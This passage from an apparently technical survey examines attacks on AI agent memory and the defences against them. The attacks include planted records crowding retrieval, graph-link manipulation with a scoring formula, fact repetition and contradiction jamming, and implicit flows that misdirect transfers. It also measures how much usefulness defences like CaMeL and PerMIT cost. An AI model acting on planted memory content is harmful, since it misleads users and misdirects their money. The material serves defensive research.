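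None of the three enforcement methods stops false answers completely. Checking content at retrieval catches some of them, but an action gate doesn't check for them. Hiding text from the planning model keeps a false statement from changing the plan, but the user still sees the statement if she asks what the email containing it says. Showing the source and date beside the answer reduces the risk if she reads them. For example, the assistant could say that an email received in March claims full refunds are available, but the company's policy record doesn't confirm this.

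### Planted items that crowd out good ones

An attacker can also affect an answer by filling the prompt's limited space for memories. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested this on DataInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code to analyse data. Its memory held records of 110 past tasks. Ten of these records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, as validated and safe.

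For each of 12 ordinary requests, the agent ran one search for shared words and another for similar meaning, and kept the top three records from each. Planted records made up 9% of the store but 23 of the 48 records retrieved (48%). They were retrieved so often because Srivastava and He had worded them like common requests, and a record had to rank highly in only one of the two searches.

The experiment was small, and the same researchers wrote both the requests and the planted records. The hostile document created the entire store, including its 100 harmless records, so the percentage might be lower in a store full of genuine memories. It measures retrieval, not whether the agent took the shortcuts. When Louck recreated the attack, undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 41% of tests, and agents with TMA-NM's gate never did. But the gate only blocks the action, so the planted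 records still take places in the prompt that better records could have had.

Fixed quotas for each store limit how many places in the prompt an attacker can take. Suppose the prompt has room for ten memories and every planted item outranks every honest one. Planted items could take all ten places if the software filled them from one shared list. Reserving four places for user claims, three for verified facts and three for tool-provided data would limit the attacker to the places reserved for the store they can write to.

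| Planted items | Shared list: places left for honest memories | Quotas: places left for user claims and verified facts | Quotas: places left for honest tool-provided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Quotas keep the billing record in the prompt, but an attacker can fill all three low-trust places with planted items and push out every legitimate document from that store. Some of those documents might have kept a place in a list shared across stores. Limiting each sender to one place would leave two for other documents. An attacker could get around that limit by writing from several addresses, so the software could make all unfamiliar senders share a single place.

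*PerMIT* excludes untrusted records from its search of trusted memory, which prevents low-trust items from displacing trusted ones. Judging memories after retrieval is less effective because planted items have already taken the places of trusted ones in the results.

### Links that change what a search selects

Quotas protect the billing record only if other people's content can't affect the search for verified facts. In a graph memory, that content can affect the search because the software links records through the people, companies and other things they mention. HippoRAG2, one such system, starts a search at the things named in the question, called seeds, and passes a score along the links. The records with the highest scores go into the prompt.

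A new link from a seed diverts some of its score away from the records it already led to. An attacker who adds links can therefore bring a different record into the prompt without putting any of their own text there. Fei and colleagues give a formula for roughly how much score the attacker's target gains:

κ = (1 − α) Σ π(s) · W / (W + str(s)), summed over the seeds s

Here π(s) is the seed's score, str(s) is the total weight of its existing links, and W is the weight of the new link. α is the share of the score that returns to the starting points at each step, which HippoRAG2 sets to 0.5. The target enters the prompt if κ is larger than the gap between the target's score and that of the lowest-ranked record selected.

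In one example, the gap was 0.00076. Four seeds had scores of about 0.001 and link weights of 3, and a fifth had a score of 0.012 and a link weight of 20. Adding one link of weight 1 from each seed gave:

κ = 0.5 × (4 × 0.001/4 + 0.012/21) ≈ 0.00079

This was just enough to move the wrong record into the last of the five places. Across the tests, adding six links changed the selection for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG2 answered through its graph.

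Fei and colleagues call the missing protection "selection integrity", which means that one writer should be able to affect another's search results only in proportion to the score of the first writer's records. Their "own-records" rule enforces this by counting a writer's links only where they touch that writer's records. They compared this rule with other defences on the two-person conversations.

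| Defence | Needed records retrieved, no attack | Questions for which the search selected a correct record, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% |
| Refuse the other speaker's writes | 21.5% | 31.7% |
| Ignore all the other speaker's links | 33.1% | 47.8% |
| Drop selected records within two steps of a suspect link | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% |

Without an attack, the search selected a correct record for about 59% of questions, so the own-records rule recovered nearly all of the loss. Dropping records near suspect links did worse than no defence, because attackers can attach their links to the records the user needs. Limiting any one writer to a quarter of the link weight at each point helped against one of six attack patterns but did little or nothing against the others.

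Besides using links, an attacker can affect the selection by repeating facts. Graphiti, another graph memory, has an optional ranking that favours the facts mentioned most often. The other speaker resubmitted about five of the user's own facts, which raised their counts without adding anything false to the memory. On questions where this tactic could work, the correct fact dropped out of the top ten 83% of the time, and the assistant gave wrong answers to 70% of the 66 questions it had previously answered correctly. When the software counted only mentions by the user or the fact's original writer, just one of those answers was still wrong.

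The own-records rule limits an attacker's influence, but an attacker can still attach many of their own records to the seeds and absorb the score that would have reached other records. In the limit, the user would lose a correct record on 9.7% of questions, though reaching that limit took thousands of planted records, more than the whole conversation contained. Fei and colleagues prove that no filter can prevent this attack if the filter keeps the links between the attacker's records and the things they mention at full weight. This is a precise case of the general argument, because the links that make a writer's records findable also give that writer influence.

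In the refund example, an email that mentions the customer's firm alongside a dozen old support cases could lead a graph search to return those cases instead of the billing record. Giving each trust level its own graph would prevent this, but the assistant would lose useful connections between stores. Neither an action gate nor a content filter would help, because the gate does not affect the search and the returned records are all genuine.

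### Choosing between permitted actions

Untrusted data can affect an action in two ways. It can supply a value, as when the assistant copies an account number from an email into a payment. Security researchers call this an explicit flow, and software can trace the number. Untrusted data can also determine whether an action happens without supplying any of its values, as when the assistant cancels licences because an email says the firm is closing. Researchers call this an implicit flow.

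TMA-NM's procedure covers only explicit flows, because it doesn't check what led the assistant to choose an action or to take it at that moment. Louck also acknowledges that the model could assemble a value from fragments in several memories, which would make an explicit flow hard to trace.

Fei and colleagues tested whether an implicit flow can misdirect money. Their agent had to identify a recipient from its memory, such as whichever of two authors was born first, and record a transfer in a test ledger. By adding links, the attacker changed which genuine records the agent read. The agent then sent 22 of 499 transfers to the wrong recipient, all of which it had got right before the attack. A check on who wrote each record allowed all 22. In a second test with a shared memory, the attack misdirected 14 of 132 transfers. The own-records rule prevented all these errors.

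An attacker may also benefit if the assistant does nothing. An email might claim that the customer disputes her refund and wants the company to wait. If the assistant then never requests the payment, the action gate has nothing to check. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the refund and alerting an employee if the assistant misses it.

Keeping the email away from the planning model is the best protection against implicit flows, although a short reply or an approver's decision can still affect the plan. An action gate gives more protection if it also checks the reason for an action. For example, the company could let the assistant cancel a licence only if the customer has requested it in the current session. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation would suit this check, but the gate requires it only when it traces a value to an untrusted memory. Requiring it for every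 irreversible action would cover many implicit flows, but it would also cause more interruptions.

### Contradictions and confirmation requests

An attacker can also obstruct an assistant without getting it to accept a false claim. Srivastava and He cite jamming attacks, in which one planted document makes a model refuse to answer certain questions. A false memory entry that contradicts another entry can have a similar effect.

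Graphiti marks a stored fact as no longer valid when a newer statement contradicts it. Fei and colleagues had another speaker add one sentence contradicting a fact the user had stated, and Graphiti marked the user's fact invalid in 158 of 187 tests. An assistant that searched only valid facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 5% when the added sentence was unrelated. A filter that removed every fact the other speaker had supported did not help, because the user's fact was still marked invalid. A-MemGuard, which compares memories with one another, prevented none of the errors, because the facts that reached the assistant were genuine. When the researchers kept the filter and also ignored invalidations caused by the other speaker, only one answer was still wrong.

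The three-store rules provide the same protection because tool-provided data can't override a verified fact. An email disputing the customer's plan may prompt a new billing check, but it can't mark the billing record invalid. If ten emails make the same claim, one check is enough.

Defences that ask for confirmation can also let an attacker block legitimate actions. Suppose an attacker emails the company the correct bank account, the one already on file. TMA-NM's gate then finds an untrusted memory supporting the payee, and the billing system counts as only one of the two trusted sources the gate requires. Read literally, the procedure would refuse a payment it would have allowed without the email. Louck also says that values from trusted tools need no confirmation, so a developer would have to build that exception into the gate.

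*PerMIT* doesn't ask again about approved values, but it sets no limit on how many requests a user may have to reject. An attacker who keeps supplying new false values could make the assistant ask repeatedly until the user starts approving requests out of habit.

The software can show all the conflicting values on one screen, limit how many approval requests each sender can trigger, and stop asking about a sender after a rejection. After that limit, the assistant should use the trusted value or leave the task unfinished, and it should never treat no answer as approval. A content filter can also remove a contradiction before the assistant sees it. Action gates and hidden text prevent the harmful action, but they make it easier for an attacker to cause delays.

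### Questions with no better evidence

For many questions, only the low-trust store contains an answer. The assistant may know a supplier's delivery date only from an email, or a restaurant's opening hours only from a web page. Quotas then have no higher-trust record to protect, and a search for supporting evidence finds none.

False records have more influence when the store holds few others. Against Sharma's defence, 37.8% of attacks succeeded when the store held about ten harmless records, compared with 8.0% when it held 20. The rate was higher with fewer records because the planted entry appeared in more of the random draws. In tests on health records by Sunil and colleagues, attacks also succeeded far more often on an empty memory than on one with a few correct records.

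Memory seems to help most when agents can't find the information elsewhere, which is also when they can't easily check it. *PerMIT*'s shared store improved some agents' scores on telephone-support tasks, where they had to learn from experience how the system behaved. It made no measurable difference on banking tasks, where agents could look up the relevant documents.

When a claim has only one low-trust source, none of the enforcement approaches can supply the missing evidence. An action gate limits the harm to false answers, hiding the text behind a reference still leaves only one source, and a judge has nothing to compare the claim with. The assistant can name its source and say that it found no confirmation, or reopen the original page in case someone has corrected it. If an email is the only source that names the firm's new finance contact, the assistant can tell an employee so, but it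 shouldn't send that contact any account details.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Even if a hostile memory's influence is limited, it can last indefinitely unless both it and its copies expire. A summary should therefore expire no later than the earliest expiry date among its sources, and retrieving a record shouldn't postpone its expiry. An attacker can still send the same email again, so expiry limits the effect of one message but not of a sustained campaign.

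*PerMIT* retires shared entries that nobody uses, but it sets no general time limit on approvals. When users dispute a shared entry, the system suspends shared use but leaves earlier personal approvals in force. A person who approved a false repair instruction could keep using it after the community rejected it, so the operator would need to notify everyone who approved the entry.

If a company discovers that a sender was hostile, it can use the parent records to delete everything that came from that sender and rewrite the affected summaries from their remaining sources. The software also has to stop retrieving the deleted material. Fei and colleagues cite *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, which found that revocation was not enforced at retrieval.

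Deleting a hostile message doesn't necessarily undo the changes it caused. Graphiti doesn't record whose statement made a fact invalid, so after deleting the statement, it can't identify which facts to restore. Links and mention counts cause the same problem. The software has to record the origin of every change to an existing record, as well as of every new record.

If nobody can tell which memories are hostile, the company may have to restore a backup or start again. In Sharma's system, changing the secret key used to sign memories invalidates every memory saved before the change, hostile and genuine alike.

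Deleting a memory also doesn't reverse a payment or correct an answer a customer has already received. TMA-NM's log of allowed and refused actions can help investigators find suspicious payments. To find false answers, the company would need a separate log of which memories were in the prompt for each reply. It could then contact every customer the assistant had wrongly promised a full refund.

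## What separation costs in usefulness and effort

Nearly everything an assistant reads is harmless, so a defence runs in every conversation but rarely has an attack to stop. Published estimates of the resulting loss of usefulness range from no detectable loss to an assistant that completes no tasks, mainly because the researchers tested very different tasks.

### Questions about past conversations

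*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four simple defences when nobody attacks. A pattern filter blocked messages containing phrases typical of injections, before the assistant could save anything from them. An origin check blocked messages that did not come from the user. A message screen had a language model judge whether each incoming message was suspicious, and a memory filter had the model decide whether to trust or drop each retrieved memory.

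The assistant used Mem0 for memory and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its model. The same model ran the screen and the memory filter. The assistant read the first 150 messages of five conversations from LoCoMo, a public collection of long dialogues. Bhowmik then tested it on 200 questions about them and another 55 that it should have declined because the answers were not in the dialogues. Bhowmik ran each version three times. The accuracy figures below are for the 200 answerable questions.

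| Defence | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% interval | Share withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | +0.7 | Includes zero | None | 0% |
| Origin check | +0.8 | Includes zero | None | 0% |
| Message screen | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 0.4% of messages | 1.5% |
| Memory filter | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 2.2% of retrieved memories | 3.0% |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved memories | 4.5% |

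No defence measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains as benefits. Blocking one message changes which memories Mem0 extracts from later messages, and scores vary a lot between versions of the store. The origin check blocked nothing, yet the score for one conversation moved by nine points.

The accuracy figures also don't show how often the memory filter withheld something useful. The filter removed at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. In a review of 50 removed memories, only two removals were justified, and 26 of the other memories were relevant to the question. In three of those 26 cases, the assistant answered wrongly with the filter and correctly without it.

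An earlier version of the study reported that the memory filter reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. About two-thirds of that drop came from running the filtered assistant on a different model from the unfiltered one. Comparisons between whole systems can easily go wrong in this way.

The origin check is the only one of the four that resembles separate stores, but its lack of a measured downside isn't evidence that separate stores have none. LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from, so the software treated all of them as the user's and the check could never block anything. In an assistant that reads email, the same rule would exclude a great deal of legitimate evidence along with the attacks, as happened in the tests by Fei and colleagues when the system refused everything the other speaker said.

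### Which tasks each defence disables

Piet and colleagues measured usefulness separately for seven kinds of harmless task, using the email assistant from their Trojan Hippo attack. They tested four defences:

- **User messages only:** the software saves nothing that the assistant or its tools wrote.
- **No saving after email:** once the assistant opens the inbox, the software saves nothing more in that session.
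- **Short memories:** the software cuts each memory to 80 characters.
- **Provable policy:** the software blocks all outgoing email once the assistant has opened the inbox or retrieved a memory from a session in which it did.

The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that retrieves chunks of past conversations. The attack rates are for attacks triggered after a hundred harmless sessions.

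| Task | No defence | User messages only | No saving after email | Short memories | Provable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after very long intervening text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something mentioned after opening the inbox | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
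| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Send a reply using a memory from an inbox session | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using an email and earlier conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 99 | 89 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
| Harmonic mean | 99 | 70 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Successful attacks | 85% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |

None of these defences impaired the assistant's ability to remember the user's preferences. The provable policy stopped every attack but also blocked replies such as "Sounds good, see you at 4pm", which the user had dictated in full. Shortening memories disabled no task but let the most attacks through.

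Several of these losses come from applying one rule to a whole session. If the user mentions a budget after opening her inbox, the second defence discards it even though she said it herself. An assistant with three stores could save her sentence as a user claim, and keep its own suggestions at a lower trust level instead of discarding them. A gate that checks individual values could also accept the text of a dictated reply, but it would need a rule that treats the user's request to reply as permission to use the sender's address, which comes from the email. Piet and colleagues didn't test a system that combined these rules.

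The provable policy scored 100% on replies that draw on an email and earlier conversations, although Piet and colleagues expected it to block these replies because the assistant has to open the inbox before sending them. The test may not have required the reply to be sent, in which case the policy reduces usefulness more than its average score suggests.

### Why the harmonic mean falls to zero

The arithmetic mean can look respectable when one kind of task fails completely. The harmonic mean of n scores gives the lowest ones much more weight:

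HM = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

With user messages only, six scores are 100 and one is 25. The arithmetic mean is 625/7, or about 89, while the harmonic mean is 7/(6/100 + 1/25) = 7/0.10 = 70. If the lowest score fell to 5, the arithmetic mean would still be about 86, but the harmonic mean would drop to about 27. As a score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the harmonic mean also approaches zero.

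A harmonic mean of zero therefore means that at least one kind of task always fails, though the assistant may still complete others. The defence may not be the cause. Gemini scored zero with no defence when it relied on its running conversation history, because older information had dropped out of the prompt.

How much a lost task matters depends on how people use the assistant. Piet and colleagues found no public data on this, so they made up three sets of weights. Applying these weights to the table above gives the provable policy a score of 90% for a user who mostly wants the assistant to remember things, 84% for balanced use and 72% for heavy email use. Without a defence, all three scores are about 99%. Even the email-heavy weights give the two tasks that the policy disables a combined weight of only 27%, so someone who uses the assistant mainly to answer email would lose more.

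### PerMIT on the same tasks

Jiang and colleagues reran these tests with other models for *PerMIT*. Their design hides untrusted memories from the planning model and asks for approval before using a value from them. The table shows harmonic means, and its first two columns of scores are for the chunk-based memory.

| Model | No defence | Provable policy | PerMIT, every approval correct | PerMIT, assistant's model approves | PerMIT, small Qwen model approves |
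|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 | 0 | 96 | 90 | 77 |
| GLM-5 | 67 | 0 | 91 | 87 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54 | 0 | 90 | 89 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 0 | 86 | 79 | 80 |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, PerMIT with the assistant's own model as approver scored 90, against 82 for no defence and zero for the provable policy, which bans outgoing email. Hiding untrusted text and asking for approval can evidently preserve tasks that the ban disables. However, no attack on this model succeeded even without a defence, so the ban added no measurable security.

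The rise from 82 to 90 can't be credited to separation, because PerMIT also searches memory differently. Its reader uses code to search the whole untrusted store, which probably finds more than the undefended assistant does by retrieving eight chunks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the effect of PerMIT's restrictions would require testing the same reader without them.

The comparison is less favorable to PerMIT with GPT-5.4, which already scored 99 with ordinary retrieval, so a better reader could improve almost nothing. With PerMIT, it scored 13 points lower even when every approval was correct, and 20 points lower when it approved its own requests.

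Comparisons within PerMIT are more reliable because the reader stays the same. They show that an approver's false alarms can make an assistant much less useful. On Kimi K2.5, replacing correct approvals with those of the small Qwen model reduced the score from 90 to 50.

### Tasks that change as the assistant works

All seven email tasks are fairly predictable. For *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks in which the assistant must revise its plan after reading something. Each task also includes a useful instruction from an outside source. For example, a shop might say at checkout that it has emailed a one-time password, so the assistant has to find the email and enter the code. By the researchers' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning.

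CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that writes its plan before reading any outside text, completed none of the 60 tasks with any of twelve models, even when there was no attack. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72%. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its fixed plan, because it cannot add a step that becomes necessary only after the plan is written.

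Other defences also lost much of their usefulness. On GPT-4o, the injection detector PIGuard reduced task completion to 10%. DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can revise it, reduced it to 30%. Some of the same researchers had developed both. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, completed 55% of tasks, but 9% of attacks on it succeeded.

CaMeL's result of zero is for a difficult class of tasks, not everyday use. Li and colleagues describe its usefulness on AgentDojo as high. They also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise stopped and waited. CaMeL relies on user approval when a policy doesn't automatically allow a value, but no user was available to give it.

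Incomplete tool descriptions can also make CaMeL fail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents and reports that it needs a description of every tool's output format, because the planning model has to write code to handle the results before it receives any. The researchers consider adding these descriptions a modest, one-time job. It is unclear whether missing descriptions contributed to the zero in AgentDyn, and CaMeL's designers don't appear to have replied publicly.

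*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also criticizes fixed plans, arguing that general-purpose agents need to revise both their plans and their security policies as they work. Its example is a CaMeL payment rule that accepts a recipient only from the user's first message. The rule would block a harmless payment whose recipient appears elsewhere, while hostile text might still increase the amount. PerMIT lets the planning model revise its plan after an approval, but Jiang and colleagues tested it on other benchmarks.

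### Instructions in the user's own email

Separation causes little difficulty when the user supplies both the facts and the request, such as when she asks for her usual seat on a train. It causes much more when an outside text has to supply the next instruction. In one AgentDyn scenario, the user says that John has emailed about updating their GitHub repository and asks the assistant to follow his instructions. The assistant then has to take instructions from a low-trust email because the user has chosen to rely on it.

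The software could treat her request as limited permission, so that John's email could justify changes to files in that repository during the current session, but not adding a new collaborator or sending files elsewhere. This would avoid most of the interruptions caused by an action gate that didn't take her request into account and asked her to approve every change. An attacker using John's account could still damage the repository, but couldn't do everything the user could, as they could if the email carried her full authority.

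A one-time password is easier to handle because it has a fixed format, a known sender and a single purpose. The software could let the assistant enter the code only on the service that requested it, and only for a login or payment that the user started.

Some of the lost usefulness in AgentDyn may also reflect reasonable caution. In another scenario, a friend emails the user her shop username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through her account. The benchmark treats this as a helpful instruction, but many users would want the assistant to check with them first.

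### Approvals, upkeep and extra model calls

*PerMIT* made 98 to 125 approval requests in 120 checks of harmless tasks, or about one per check. The checks were designed to use memory, so everyday conversations would probably need fewer.

Users can avoid some approvals by sharing them. In a simulated community of 120 users and 122 shared entries, sharing cut required approvals by an average of 2.36 per user, or 38%, which implies a drop from about 6.2 to 3.9. Raising the number of users who must approve an entry from three to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user.

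Waiting for approval also keeps useful knowledge out of the trusted store. In PerMIT's telephone-support experiment, new agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88 with all 71 entries from earlier agents, and 0.80 with the 48 that had passed review. The differences were smaller with Kimi K2.5 (0.90 and 0.89) and GLM-5 (1.00 and 0.97). Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the comparison included no attacks.

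Review work grew more slowly than the store. With Sonnet, raising the number of agents from 24 to 90 increased shared entries from 7 to 48, while reviews per agent rose only from 13.9 to 14.3. On the other two models, reviews per agent fell. These figures cover only the initial reviews. Someone also has to recheck facts as they go out of date, and there is little published evidence on how much work that takes.

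For a company, the amount of extra work depends mostly on which checks need a person. Software can easily compare thousands of subscription plans with a billing system. If 2% of 10,000 customers changed their bank details each year and each change needed a ten-minute phone call, the calls would take about 33 hours a year. Doing without promotion would save this work but leave more tasks unfinished, as it did in Louck's tests.

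Developers also have to write a policy for each tool and revise it when the tool changes. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison of defences because CaMeL depends heavily on its own interpreter and on policies written for each benchmark. Using a generic substitute for these would have replaced the core of the design.

The extra computation depends on how the separation is enforced. An action gate like TMA-NM's takes microseconds and doesn't call a model. Bhowmik's two model-based filters added 1.5% and 3.0% to the assistant's token use, partly because each verdict was a single word. PerMIT's reader probably needs considerably more computation, since each search can involve several rounds of writing and running code, with further model calls for long records. A model acting as approver adds another call for each request.
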